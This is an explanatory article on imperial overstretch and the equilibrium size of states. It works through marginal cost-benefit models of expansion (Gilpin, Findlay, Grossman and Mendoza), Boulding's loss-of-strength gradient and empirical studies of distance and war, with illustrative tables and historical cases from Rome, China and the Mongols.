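# Imperial overstretch and the equilibrium size of states

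## The rule that expansion stops when its costs catch up with its gains

Imperial overstretch is the condition of a state whose commitments cost more than its economy can support in the long run. The idea is part of a larger body of theory about the size of states, to which economists, historians and scholars of international relations have contributed. Much of that theory is based on the proposition that a state expands for as long as the next piece of territory yields more than it costs to take and hold, and that a state that goes further weakens itself. A state's equilibrium size is the size at which it gains nothing by growing or shrinking, given its technology, people and rivals.

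Mark Elvin, a historian of China, asked in 1973 why empires expanded as far as they did and no further, what allowed them to hold those frontiers, and why the larger ones usually broke up after a time. He thought that historians and sociologists had neglected this general problem. In *Towards A Model of Territorial Expansion and the Limits of Empire*, the economist Ronald Findlay starts from Elvin's question and makes the same complaint about economists, who generally take a country's borders as given even though rival powers once fought over every one of them.

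### Costs and gains at the margin

The usual answer relies on the economic idea of a margin. The marginal gain of expansion is what the next unit of territory yields, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to take and hold. Suppose a ruler can annex provinces one at a time, starting with the rich land next door and moving outward to land that is poorer and harder to guard. The figures below are illustrative and can be read in any unit of yearly revenue.

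| Province added | Yield | Cost | Gain or loss on this province | Surplus of the whole empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 2 | +8 | 8 |
| 2nd | 9 | 3 | +6 | 14 |
| 3rd | 8 | 4 | +4 | 18 |
| 4th | 7 | 5 | +2 | 20 |
| 5th | 6 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 6th | 5 | 7 | −2 | 18 |
| 7th | 4 | 8 | −4 | 14 |
| 8th | 3 | 9 | −6 | 8 |
| 9th | 2 | 10 | −8 | 0 |

A calculating ruler takes the first four provinces and may take the fifth, which brings in exactly what it costs. He does not take the sixth, because it would lower his surplus from 20 to 18.

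A ruler who watches the average return per province, instead of the return on the newest one, will expand too far. With six provinces the empire takes in 45 and spends 27, so the average province earns 3 a year, and the treasury's totals don't show that the newest one loses 2. If he keeps annexing until the empire as a whole stops paying, he will go on to the ninth province, when the state will be about twice its best size and have no surplus. The average stays positive after new provinces start losing money because it still includes the cheap early conquests, whose profits cover the losses at the edge.

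Roman emperors seem to have had some grasp of this rule. In the preface to his *Roman History*, written in the second century AD, Appian recalls seeing envoys at Rome from poor peoples who offered themselves as subjects. The emperor turned them away because they would be of no use to him. Appian also says that the Romans spent more on some of their existing subjects than they received from them, but kept them because giving them up seemed dishonourable. Appian admired the empire and gives no financial accounts for any province, so his preface is better evidence of how people talked about expansion than of what it cost.

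The costs and gains would be hard to measure in any case. A frontier province may bring in less revenue than it costs to hold and still be worth having, if it keeps raiders out of a rich province behind it. Its gains then include the damage it prevents, which no tax register records.

The table also combines two costs that fall at different times. If 3 of the 7 charged to the sixth province repays the money spent on conquering it and the other 4 pays for the garrison, the ruler should leave the province alone before the war, since it would cost 7 and bring in only 5. After the war, he owes the 3 whether or not he keeps the province. Keeping it costs another 4 and brings in 5, so he should keep it. Equilibrium size is therefore more a range than a point, because a state can have good reason to keep land that it should not have conquered.

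### Gilpin's rule and Lattimore's limit

The best-known statement of the rule in international relations is in the political scientist Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). Gilpin's Assumption 2, in the chapter *Stability and Change*, is that a state will try to change the international system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Assumption 3, in the chapter *Growth and Expansion*, is that the state will expand its territory, political influence or economic reach until the marginal costs of further change equal or exceed the marginal benefits.

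In Gilpin's account, expansion at first makes further expansion easier, because new territory brings in revenue that pays for the next conquest and a larger state enjoys economies of scale. If this continued indefinitely, one state would end up ruling everything. None has, and Gilpin gives several reasons: deserts and forests, coalitions of threatened rivals, regions that expect to do better alone, and a ruling society that grows rich and becomes less willing to take risks. A state therefore tends to grow rapidly at first and then more slowly. The table shows steadily falling gains, so it describes only the later stage.

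Gilpin's rule concerns the costs and benefits a ruler expects, and he counts a ruler as rational if he weighs them, even if ignorance leads him to the wrong result. That is a reasonable way to treat decisions, but it makes the rule very hard to refute. Wherever a border lies, a historian can conclude afterwards that costs must have met gains there, and if the state then collapses, he can add that its ruler misjudged them. Gilpin offers his ideas only as generalisations from historical experience. He says that scholars could turn many of them into testable hypotheses, but leaves that task for another book. A test would need a measure of costs and gains that is not inferred from the border's position, or a case in which the cost changed and the border moved.

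*Inner Asian Frontiers of China* (Lattimore 1940), a study of the long frontier between China and the nomads of the steppe, comes close to supplying such a case. Lattimore reached much the same rule forty years before Gilpin. Findlay quotes his description of a major imperial boundary as "the optimal limit of growth of one particular society". At that limit, in Lattimore's terms, "centripetal gain" turns into "centrifugal loss", meaning that further land drains the centre instead of enriching it.

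Lattimore argues that Chinese society grew up around irrigated farming and met increasing returns as it spread south and east. Returns diminished toward the steppe, because the land became steadily harder to irrigate. Good land gave way to worse gradually, and the Chinese could learn only by trial how far their way of life was worth extending. Findlay reports a similar view of Rome from the historian C. R. Whittaker, who rejects the old idea of the Rhine and the Danube as natural frontiers, since neither river was an impenetrable barrier. Gilpin, by contrast, ranks natural barriers among the most important limits on expansion. The two positions are compatible if a river or a desert makes the land beyond it more expensive to take, since some states at some times will still find the expense worthwhile.

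The Manchus, who took Peking in 1644 and ruled China until 1911, first stopped at the Gobi desert. Lattimore writes that subduing the Mongols on the far side would have required expensive campaigns, with no new revenue to make up for them. Within a hundred years the Northern and Western Mongols were at war with each other, so the Manchus could intervene at much less cost, and they became overlords of both. This is better evidence for the marginal rule than any single border could be, because the same dynasty stopped in a different place when the cost of expanding into the same country changed. But it depends on Lattimore's reading of Manchu motives, and the dynasty's position in China had also changed in the meantime.

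### Stopping, overshooting and a shrinking limit

Discussions of imperial decline often conflate three claims: that a state stops expanding at its limit, that it expands past it, and that the limit itself moves inward.

The ruler reaches his limit at five provinces. If he goes on to seven because he overrates the land or underrates the garrisons it will need, he overshoots that limit and his surplus falls from 20 to 14. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* deals with statesmen who exaggerate the benefits of expansion and underrate its costs.

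If the ruler keeps his five provinces while his neighbours acquire better weapons, so that each province costs 2 more to hold, the fourth province only breaks even and the fifth loses 2. The empire's total surplus drops from 20 to 10, and its best size falls to three or four provinces. The state is now too large, although the ruler has annexed nothing more and made no mistake. Gilpin thinks this is normal. His Assumption 4, in the chapter *Equilibrium and Decline*, is that the cost of maintaining the status quo tends to rise faster than the capacity to pay for it.

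The two claims need different evidence. A historian who argues that an empire overshot has to show that its last conquests never looked likely, on a sober estimate, to gain more than they cost, while one who argues that the limit moved inward has to show that the gains once exceeded the costs and later ceased to. Accounts from the empire's final decades would look much the same in either case. The remedies also differ. Better judgement before a war prevents overshooting, but it doesn't help a state whose limit has moved inward, which must find new revenue, cut its costs or give something up.

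"Imperial overstretch", a phrase the historian Paul Kennedy made famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), covers both overshooting and the shrinking limit. Findlay explains it as a tendency of empires to press beyond their rational limits, but his example, the Habsburgs, is of an empire refusing to let go. They wasted the riches of their overseas possessions on trying to hold Flanders and other European inheritances. Kennedy's remarks about the United States fit the shrinking limit better. In a passage quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's review of the book, *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, he describes the country as having inherited strategic commitments from decades earlier.

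Kennedy's test for overstretch also differs from Gilpin's. He wrote, in a sentence that History News Network reprints, that American interests and obligations had far outgrown the country's power to defend them all at once. A state can fail that test and still gain more than it spends, if its enemies never attack everywhere at the same time. A state can also be past its best size for a long time before it runs out of money. In the table, each added province loses money from the sixth onward, but the empire as a whole covers its costs up to the ninth. Someone who calls an empire overstretched may mean that it would be richer if it were smaller or that it cannot meet its obligations, and the second charge is much more serious.

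### Direct rule, tribute and influence

The table treats a province as either inside or outside the empire, but historical empires also had looser and cheaper arrangements available. Findlay uses the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between "territorial" empires, which conquer and administer their land directly, and "empires of domination", which exact tribute and control their subjects indirectly. Gilpin's list of what states want also includes influence over the behaviour of other states and over the world economy, neither of which requires governing anyone.

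Direct rule gives the centre all the tax revenue, but the centre must pay for the officials and the garrison. Under tribute, a local king pays most of the cost of government and passes on part of the proceeds, and the overlord needs an army mainly to deter default. Influence may require no more than subsidies and credible threats, but it secures only partial compliance. Findlay points out that the marginal rule covers tribute as well as conquest, since extracting tribute also takes people and resources away from production.

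An empire therefore has a different margin for each form of rule. Under direct rule, the sixth province in the table yields 5 and costs 7. As a tributary it might hand over 2 and cost 1 to keep in line, so the ruler would gain by making it a vassal even though he would lose by annexing it. Appian reports that the Romans gave kings to a great many peoples whom they did not want under their own government. Lattimore describes how the Manchus built an inner frontier zone close to China and, beyond it, an outer belt of peoples "under control but not under direct rule".

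Under loose control, a ruler also has to give vassals more and more to keep them loyal. Lattimore describes how the men whom Chinese dynasties appointed to govern the frontier came to draw their power from the steppe and began to ask for more, knowing that they could ride out of reach of punishment. In the sixteenth century the Mongol prince Altan Khan raided northern China for decades, and the Chinese rewarded him with the title of Obedient and Loyal Prince. His most important demand was for the right to hold trading fairs, whose revenue could replace his plunder. The Manchus divided Mongol lands among a growing number of princes so that no vassal could become strong enough to bargain.

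Gilpin argues that in the modern world economic expansion has partly replaced conquest. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth acted as hegemons, states strong enough to set the main rules for the states around them. They kept trade open and managed the international monetary system because, in his view, they gained more from this than it cost them. The marginal rule applies to hegemons as well as empires, but the limit of a hegemon's expansion can no longer be seen from the territory it holds.

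The falling yields and rising costs in the table are assumptions, and a theory of the size of states has to explain them. Gilpin reports Elvin's suggestion that an empire's costs grow geometrically with its size while its resources grow only arithmetically, because a larger empire needs a bigger army on its borders and a bigger bureaucracy to run it. The point about borders is doubtful on its own, because when a round territory doubles its radius, its border doubles but its area quadruples, so each acre should cost less to defend. The extra burden must come from other frictions. An army takes workers from the fields, soldiers and orders have to travel long distances, governors pursue their own aims, the peoples under one government differ, land further out yields less, and upkeep rises as rivals catch up.

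## Soldiers against workers: a model of where an empire stops

Every soldier an empire recruits is a worker it loses, and this is enough by itself to set a limit to its territory. Findlay built a model on that trade-off in 1994 and published it as a book chapter in 1996. He imagines a tribe, such as the early Romans or the Han Chinese, living at a single point on a featureless plain and surrounded by enemies who have no strategy of their own. The tribe has N people. L of them work the land and A serve in the army, so L + A = N. Output Q depends on labour and on territory T:

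Q = Q(L, T)

Doubling both labour and land doubles output, but adding more of one while the other stays fixed brings smaller and smaller increases. The army holds a circle around the home base. The circle's radius r grows with the army, at a diminishing rate, and the territory is

T = aπ · r(A)²

where a is a constant. Findlay and O'Rourke (2010), in *War, Trade and Natural Resources*, attribute the diminishing rate to longer supply lines and the other difficulties of fighting far from home. They also stress that A is a standing force, because the tribe has to go on holding whatever land it takes.

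### The stopping condition

When the tribe moves one person from the fields to the army, it loses what that person would have grown, which is the marginal product of labour, Q_L. In return its territory grows by T′(A), and each extra unit of land raises output by Q_T. The tribe should go on recruiting while the new land adds more than the lost worker did, and stop when

Q_L = Q_T · T′(A), where T′(A) = 2aπ · r(A) · r′(A)

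The expression for T′(A) comes from differentiating the area of the circle. The 1994 text leaves out the factor r(A), which appears because a ring of a given width holds more land the farther out it lies. This geometric advantage of large territories works against the limit on the empire's size. If doubling the army lengthens the radius by more than about 41 per cent, the territory more than doubles and the land held per soldier rises. The basic model therefore assumes that the radius grows too slowly for this to happen.

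The table illustrates the model for a tribe of 100 people with Q = √(L·T) and T = c√A, where c, set at 10 here, measures how effective the tribe's soldiers are against the enemy. With these functions, four times as many soldiers hold twice as much land.

| Soldiers | Workers | Territory | Output | Gain from one more soldier | Loss from one fewer worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 32 | 53.3 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
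| 20 | 80 | 45 | 59.8 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 33 | 67 | 57 | 62.0 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 59.5 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 70 | 30 | 84 | 50.1 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

An extra soldier adds Q/4A and an extra worker adds Q/2L. These are equal when there are twice as many workers as soldiers, so the best division is 33 soldiers and 67 workers. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski called the fraction of a population under arms its military participation ratio and treated it as a given feature of each society. In this model, the ratio follows from the technology of farming and war.

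Output hardly changes near its peak. With 20 to 50 soldiers, the tribe produces within about 4 per cent of the maximum, while its territory ranges from 45 to 71. A ruler could have an army much larger or smaller than the best size and barely notice the lost output, so even a correct model of this kind would predict an empire's borders only loosely.

### Better weapons and better farming

If c doubles to 20, so that each soldier wins twice as much land, the tribe's best army is still 33 soldiers, but it holds 115 units of land instead of 57. An extra soldier now adds more land, but taking a worker from the fields also loses more output, because each worker has more land to farm. With the square-root formula, these two effects cancel exactly. Better weapons would enlarge the army if land could easily replace labour, and would shrink it if workers couldn't make much use of extra land.

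The same reasoning applies when the enemy improves. Findlay mentions that the steppe nomads took up iron weapons after contact with China, and that Germanic tribes learnt from Rome, partly by serving as mercenaries in its army. If such diffusion lowers c from 10 to 8, the tribe's best territory falls by a fifth, to 46, and holding the old border would take about 52 soldiers instead of 33. If c fell to 5, holding it would take more than 130 soldiers, which exceeds the tribe's whole population of 100.

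Better farming can increase or reduce the best army size, because it makes both conquered land and lost workers more valuable. An improvement that raises output by the same proportion whatever the mix of land and labour doesn't change the best size. One that favours land increases it, and one that favours labour reduces it. For example, if a new technique raises land's exponent in the formula from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers labour's from 0.5 to 0.4, the best army grows from 33 to 43. If the exponents change the other way, it shrinks to 25.

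### Taking in the conquered

So far the tribe has killed or expelled everyone it conquered. Historical empires more often enslaved, taxed or assimilated people, and the next version of the model lets the population N grow with the territory. A soldier then brings in land and the people living on it, and the stopping condition becomes

Q_L = [Q_T + Q_L · N′(T)] · T′(A)

where N′(T) is the number of people on each extra unit of land. Findlay and O'Rourke show that an empire which absorbs its subjects should have more land as well as more people. The additional farm workers make labour less scarce and land more valuable, so a recruit costs less and wins more. Suppose that in the example every two units of land come with one new inhabitant. The best army rises from 33 to 59, the territory from 57 to 77 and the population from 100 to 138. Many historians of antiquity, they report, credit Rome's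 size and long life to its willingness to grant citizenship, and think that the Greek city-states stayed small because they guarded theirs so jealously.

The arithmetic may also explain why the Greeks excluded newcomers. Total output in the example rises from 62 to 78, but output per head falls from 0.62 to 0.56. If the newcomers receive equal shares, the founders end up poorer than if they had kept the land and turned the people away, so a citizen assembly voting on its members' own incomes could reasonably have refused to admit them. Inclusion is the better choice in the model because the model maximises total output, regardless of who receives it.

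### Factories and arms

In Findlay's version, an industrial people has less reason to conquer than a farming one. Manufacturing needs workers and capital but no land, so it competes with the army for people without making territory more useful. Suppose that anyone in the original tribe can now make goods worth 0.6 in a workshop. At the old optimum, one more farmer or soldier added less than 0.5, so people leave both occupations for workshops until one more farmer or soldier would also add 0.6. The best army size drops to 12 and the territory to 35, while total income rises from 62 to 67.

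The conclusion can fail if labour is scarce at home and plentiful across the border. The Burmese kings who fought Thailand from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century wanted to bring back Thais, especially skilled craftsmen, and had little interest in holding land.

It can also fail because factories make weapons. If the workshops in the example raise c from 10 to 15, the best army is 27 and the territory 78, well above the farming tribe's 57 despite fewer soldiers. (This leaves out the labour that goes into the weapons.) The model cannot settle which effect is stronger, but the nineteenth century is strong evidence that the effect of weapons is. Findlay and O'Rourke describe how armed steamboats, breech-loading rifles, machine guns and quinine let Europe's industrial powers advance from the coasts of Asia and Africa deep into the interior. Those powers had a large lead over the peoples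 they attacked, and Findlay expects industry to promote conquest mainly while only the empire has the new weapons.

### Small and large stable sizes

If soldiers instead become more effective at first as their numbers grow, and less effective only beyond some size, territory follows an S-shaped curve and an empire can have two stable sizes. For example, a chief raises regiments one at a time. The first adds 2 to yearly output, the next two each subtract 1, and three more add 1, 3 and 2. If he looks only one step ahead, he stops after the first regiment with a gain of 2, though raising all six would bring a gain of 6. The larger size is better only because the later gains outweigh the earlier losses, which an S-shaped curve doesn't guarantee.

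Findlay uses this to explain apparently sudden conquests: those of the Arabs after Islam had united the tribes of the peninsula, the Mongols under Genghis Khan, and the Zulus under Shaka in the early nineteenth century. In each case an exceptional leader carried his people past the losing stage, and expansion then paid for itself. For the Mongols, Findlay and O'Rourke count tribes instead of regiments. Genghis Khan's career is consistent with the losing stage being the hard part. Born around 1162, he became master of all the Mongol tribes only in 1206, and Findlay and O'Rourke quote the historian Michal Biran's remark that uniting the eastern steppe took him longer than conquering half the world.

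However, nobody has measured these curves, and the leader enters from outside the model, so the theory can be made to fit any sudden conquest after the event. Climate is a rival explanation. *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households* links good pasture to large, stable alliances of herding households, and cites research that found drought in Mongolia from 1180 to 1190 and exceptional rain from 1211 to 1225. Rich grass could have raised the return on larger groups until the losing stage disappeared, and then an ordinary chief might have done as well. The rain, though, came after the tribes united in 1206, so it can help explain the conquests but not the union. *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s* reports dry conditions on the Mongolian plateau from 1218 to 1260, overlapping the supposed wet years, and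 suggests that drought drove the Mongols west.

The model also has difficulty explaining why all three conquests proved hard to sustain, since a state that has reached the larger stable size should stay there. Findlay turns to the medieval Arab historian Ibn Khaldun, who held that conquerors succeed through group solidarity, or *assabiya*, and lose that solidarity after a time. This may well be right, but then solidarity determines the size of the empire, and the model takes solidarity as given.

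### When the enemy also chooses

Real neighbours raise armies in response. In the last extension, two empires share a circle of fixed size. The Heartland holds the inner disc, and the Rimland holds the ring around it. The border depends on the size of both armies. Each side's reaction function gives its best army size for every size of the other's army. Where the two functions cross, neither side gains by changing the size of its army, and Findlay calls this a balance of power. He assumes that each side's best army shrinks as its rival's grows.

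Other assumptions give the opposite response. If two states of 100 people each divide 100 units of land in proportion to their armies, and each produces √(L·T) as before, one state's best army is 23 soldiers when its rival has 10, 33 when the rival has 33 and 38 when the rival has 60. Each side arms because the other does, and they settle at 33 soldiers each, with each holding 50 units of land and producing about 58. If each kept a single soldier, the border would be in the same place and each would produce about 70, but neither can safely disarm alone. Findlay and O'Rourke credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the general point that when one country uses resources to grab from others, they use theirs for deterrence, and total output falls.

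Where the border lies depends on both economies and both armies. China could be much richer than the nomads around it and still hold less land, since its industry and compact farmland made further territory less important. Rivalry between states can change how important further territory is. In the early fifteenth century the Ming dynasty sent fleets into the Indian Ocean that were larger and better equipped than anything the Europeans had. The court ended the voyages in the 1430s because it thought they wasted resources it needed against the nomads. Findlay and O'Rourke doubt that this would have happened if China had been divided among several competing states.

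### Buying, threatening or attacking

The circle in these models grows acre by acre, and the people outside it can only resist. Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Annexation or Conquest?*, consider whole countries whose rulers can also sell or surrender. A country is worth ω to its present rulers and k·ω to Rome. The factor k is above one if the country would be worth more inside the empire, perhaps because trade would grow or because its troops would help to guard the frontier. Rome can spend g on legions and the rulers can spend h on defence. Rome's chance of winning is

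p = θg / (θg + h)

where θ measures how effective the legions are against the defences. Rome moves first. The rulers then choose the h that maximises (1 − p)ω − h, which gives h = √(θgω) − θg. Once g reaches ω/θ, resistance costs more than it can save and they spend nothing. Rome foresees this and maximises pkω − g. As long as θk is below 2, its best force is k²θω/4 and its chance of winning is θk/2. At 2 or above it sends ω/θ and the country capitulates.

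Rome can therefore attempt conquest with a modest force and risk losing. It can instead send a force so large that the rulers give in, which Grossman and Mendoza call coerced annexation. In uncoerced annexation, Rome sends no legions and pays the rulers ω for their consent, for a gain of (k − 1)ω. The table shows the results for illustrative countries worth 100 to their rulers.

| k | θ | Gain from buying | Cost of legions | Chance of success | Expected gain from force | Best choice |
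|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 50% | 25 | Attack |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 100% | 75 | Threaten |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 | Buy |

A state may also have good soldiers but too few to frighten anyone. If Rome could field only 16 in the second row, the rulers would fight and Rome would win four times out of five. Grossman and Mendoza explain the Mongols this way. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million at the start of the thirteenth century and had to defeat many enemies whom a larger army of the same quality could have frightened into submission.

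Roman history has examples of each strategy. By the second century BC the legions had a formidable reputation, and most of the Greek states submitted after few battles. The legions were less reliable against the Germans and the Parthians, but friendly rulers on those frontiers were valuable as buffers and as suppliers of archers and cavalry, so Rome bought their cooperation with land and subsidies. Herod of Judea received part of the plateau around the Golan in 24–23 BC, and the chiefs of the Marcomanni and Quadi, two Germanic peoples, received subsidies. Dacia, in what is now Romania, already had organised trade and fine metalwork, so Rome could add little to its value and could not profitably buy out its rulers. The emperor Trajan attacked it instead and annexed it in AD 106. According to Findlay and O'Rourke, the treasure he seized more than paid for five years of war.

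In the simplest version of the model, Rome always gains something by sending legions, so it should want every country. Grossman and Mendoza avoid this result by adding a fixed cost f that Rome pays whenever it sends an army. If k and θ both equal 1, an attack is worth ω/4 before that cost, where ω is the country's worth to its own rulers. If f is 30, Rome leaves alone any country with ω below 120, so the empire passes over poor countries and may take richer ones. Where k is above 1, the army doesn't set the limit, because Rome can gain by buying a country even if its legions are useless there. The empire then stops where Rome can no longer make a country worth more than it is to its own rulers. Grossman and Mendoza use "annexation" for alliances under Roman leadership as well as for direct rule.

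The Roman cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because nobody has measured k or θ apart from the strategies they are supposed to explain. This leaves room to choose k to fit each case, as the treatment of wealth shows. Many client states had primitive economies, so k was high because Rome could improve them. Scotland was "hopelessly poor", so k was low and Rome stayed out, yet k was also low in Dacia, which was rich.

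Grossman and Mendoza's account of the early wars in Italy is also open to dispute. They treat Rome's struggles with its Latin and Etruscan neighbours as attempted conquests, and argue that a part-time army was too small to coerce anyone and that Rome had too little to offer. The archaeologist Nicola Terrenato argues in *The Early Roman Expansion into Italy* (2019) that violent conquest was comparatively rare. He thinks that leading families in many Italian towns brought their communities over to Rome because it protected landowners, asked for little and admitted newcomers to its own elite. He acknowledges that parts of his reconstruction are conjectural. If he is right, uncoerced annexation began centuries earlier than the theory allows, and the people who agreed to it cared more about their families than about any state.

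### Whose gains and whose costs

Terrenato's families are a problem for both models, which assume that a single decision-maker on each side receives all the gains and bears all the costs. The Roman Republic had no such decision-maker. *The Calculus of Conquests* (Coats and Pecquet 2013) describes how victorious generals controlled the movable booty and shared it with their troops, while the Senate received the land. Candidates for command bribed voters with the expected proceeds. Julius Caesar went to Spain owing 6.25 million denarii, at a time when a labourer earned less than one a day, and the booty cleared his debts. None of what he later took from Gaul reached the public treasury.

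In the worked example, if a general keeps all the gain from new land but bears only half the cost of each soldier, he recruits 50 soldiers instead of 33. He stops when another soldier adds half as much as a worker. Coats and Pecquet see such a subsidy in the land that Roman generals promised their veterans from about 100 BC, often at the expense of other Roman landowners. They think expansion would otherwise have stopped during the second century BC, when soldiers were bearing a growing share of its cost.

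Their budget figures fit this account, though they are very rough estimates from the historian Tenney Frank. Between 200 and 157 BC the treasury took in about 442 million denarii from booty, indemnities, provincial taxes and Spanish mines, and spent about 473 million on the army, the navy and their supplies. The treasury did not quite recover the cost of war, but its receipts exclude most of the booty, which generals and soldiers kept.

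Expansion should then slow once one man received the gains and bore the costs, and under Augustus it did. He cut the legions from sixty to about thirty, and compared risky conquests to fishing with a golden hook. But by then, as Coats and Pecquet also say, Rome had used up nearly all its rich and weak neighbours. Because the regime changed at the same time as returns fell, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed to the slowdown.

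Taxes can have a similar effect even without ambitious generals. Findlay notes that a ruler who taxes workers but not soldiers will have too large an army, because men compare army pay with after-tax farm wages. A ruler who has trouble collecting taxes will have too small an army, and his empire will stop short of its best size.

The assumption that rulers want output is just as doubtful. Findlay and O'Rourke consider a conqueror like Alexander or Napoleon, who wants land for glory. If he fields 50 soldiers in the example, he gains about 23 per cent more territory and loses only 4 per cent of output. But if each soldier earns what one more worker would add to output, the army's pay rises from a quarter of output to half. Taxation comes under strain long before output falls much, and such an empire has little in reserve when someone attacks it.

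Pietri, Tazdaït and Vahabi (2013), in *Empire-building and Price competition*, argue that an empire's aim depends on who rules it. A warrior caste wants the largest army and territory, a monarch wants the most tribute, and a merchant empire such as Venice wants cheap protection for its traders. Suppose that each person in the example needs 0.5 units of food to survive. A monarch who takes everything above that level would still choose 33 soldiers, because the total need for food is the same however he divides his people. Warriors would add soldiers until the remaining workers could barely feed everyone, at about 70 soldiers and 84 units of land. With the same population, plain and weapons, the warriors' empire would be almost half as large again as the monarch's.

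Neither model includes the cost of governing. Rome fits that assumption fairly well because its army absorbed 40 to 50 per cent of revenue, while self-governing cities and co-opted local elites did much of the administration. The omission would be far more serious for an empire that replaced such elites with its own officials.

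## Distance and the reach of armies and orders

In Findlay's model, each additional recruit wins an army less land than the last, partly because the army is fighting farther from home. The model does not specify how quickly distance weakens the army. Kenneth Boulding, an economist and peace activist, had already described this effect in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) as the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a state's usable military strength falls with distance from its base. Pickering (2012) quotes Boulding's summary, "the further, the weaker", in *Proximity, maps and conflict*.

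### Where two powers meet

Take two powers whose capitals lie D kilometres apart. One has strength A at home and the other has strength B, and each loses c for every kilometre its forces travel. At a point s kilometres from the first capital, the first power can bring A − cs to bear and the second B − c(D − s). The boundary lies where the two are equal:

A − cs = B − c(D − s)

Solving for s gives

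s = D/2 + (A − B)/(2c)

The first term is the midpoint between the capitals. The second is the extra ground the stronger power holds, and it grows as c falls. The table uses A = 10, B = 8 and D = 1,000 km.

| Strength lost per km (c) | Boundary, km from the stronger capital | Strength of each side there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 700 | 6.5 |
| 0.004 | 750 | 7 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 8 |

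In the last row the boundary has reached the weaker capital. If c falls any further, the stronger power is superior even there, and the weaker state survives only if its neighbour leaves it alone. In Boulding's terms, the weaker state is no longer "unconditionally viable".

In the table, home strengths stay the same and both powers get the same improvement in transport, but the weaker one loses 400 kilometres. Better transport magnifies the effect of differences in strength, because distance was protecting the weaker side. Two equal powers would meet at the midpoint whatever the value of c, but their border would be less stable when c is lower. One extra unit of strength moves it 50 kilometres when c is 0.01 and 250 kilometres when c is 0.002.

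The formula holds home strengths fixed, although conquered land usually brings taxes and recruits. If each kilometre of the line transferred 0.005 units of strength from the loser to the winner, the boundary in the first row would settle at 700 kilometres instead of 600. With a transfer of 0.008 units, it would reach the weaker capital. By Gilpin's marginal rule, applied here to military strength, nothing on the line would stop the advance if each kilometre yielded as much strength as the winner lost in crossing it.

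The two powers may also lose strength at different rates. If the weaker one cut its loss to 0.002 while the stronger one stayed at 0.01, the boundary would move to 333 kilometres and the weaker power would hold two-thirds of the line. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) complain that scholars of international relations tend to treat military capabilities as "undifferentiated goods". A navy and an army of the same cost have different gradients, and a single figure for a state's strength does not show that difference.

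### Forward bases

A state can also shorten the distance its army must travel by stationing part of it far from home. Suppose the stronger power in the first row keeps 2 units at its capital and the other 8 at a base 500 kilometres out, with supplies stocked in peacetime. The boundary then moves from 600 kilometres to 750. Without the base, the state would need a strength of 13 to push the boundary that far.

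According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Boulding similarly thought that during the Cold War it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total force, especially its nuclear force. But a base needs supplies even in peacetime, and usually the consent of a host. The 8 units in the example are also 500 kilometres away if another enemy attacks the capital from the opposite side.

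### Whether distance still matters

Boulding came to suspect that modern technology was eroding the gradient. In 2004 President George W. Bush announced that tens of thousands of American troops would return from bases in Europe and Asia, reasoning that a more mobile force could deploy from home. Aircraft can carry soldiers quickly, but most of what an army needs still goes by sea. When the United States moved its forces to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991, ships carried about 85 per cent of the dry cargo. Rivals also acquire faster transport, and a country that can afford to overcome distance today may not always be able to.

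In *The Death of Distance?*, Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006) argue that relative costs determine whom a state deals with or fights. If reaching a neighbour costs 1 and reaching a distant country costs 10, halving both still leaves the distant country ten times as expensive to reach. They find that distance continued to affect disputes and wars between states as the world globalised, and they reject the idea that quarrels over territory alone explain this. But Boulding's formula depends on absolute costs, so cheaper transport could change who wins wars without much changing who fights whom.

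The result may also depend on how distance is measured. Mexico City and Washington are about 3,000 kilometres apart, yet Mexico and the United States shared a long border when they went to war in 1846. Pickering therefore used maps that track border changes year by year to build ten measures of distance, some between capitals and some between borders. He compared them with 553,274 records, each covering one pair of states in one year between 1946 and 2001. In 294 of these, about one in 1,900, the two states were at war. He concludes that distance remains important and that each kind of measure can be significant.

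A link between distance and war is only indirect evidence that states lose strength over distance, because neighbours also have more to quarrel about. Markowitz (2013), in *Going the Distance*, examines the mechanism more directly by measuring how far states send their forces. Using data from 1870 onward, he finds that states send forces farther and more often when projecting power becomes cheaper. He expects growing wealth to have the same effect. Wealth complicates the analysis, however, because larger and more powerful countries have stronger incentives to fight as well as better means, as Hegre (2008) argues in *Gravitating toward War*.

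A more distinctive prediction of the gradient is that fighting should cluster near the boundary, because the weaker side should give way wherever it is clearly outmatched. Scholars have long disagreed about whether states fight more when they are equally powerful or when one dominates. Patrick Hulme, Erik Gartzke, Alex Braithwaite and Lauren Gilbert argue in *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) that comparisons of power are misleading when they ignore the gradient.

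Gartzke and Braithwaite designed a test in an earlier working paper. Each observation was a pair of states in one year at one place on the globe. That makes about 100 billion observations, too many to assemble, so they used every place where a dispute had occurred and a random sample of the others. Disputes were most likely where the two states' capabilities, discounted for distance, were roughly equal. This is good support for Boulding, though the choice of discount matters because it determines where the capabilities are equal.

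Taiwan lies about 100 miles from mainland China and more than 7,000 from the United States. In 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, Hulme and Gartzke cite the American admiral Phil Davidson's view that China's forces were far inferior to America's overall but roughly equal near China's own shores. Satellite surveillance and long-range missiles have made it harder to approach a well-armed opponent, so technology can increase the strength an attacker loses with distance as well as reduce it.

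Hulme and Gartzke also think that a state's interest in a conflict fades with distance. In Vietnam the United States could deliver overwhelming force, but it was hard to persuade Americans to keep supporting a war in a country many had never heard of. They conclude that America loses when it fights far from home. This is hard to establish from American wars alone, because nearly all the recent ones have been far away. The United States also won one of those distant wars, in the Gulf in 1991.

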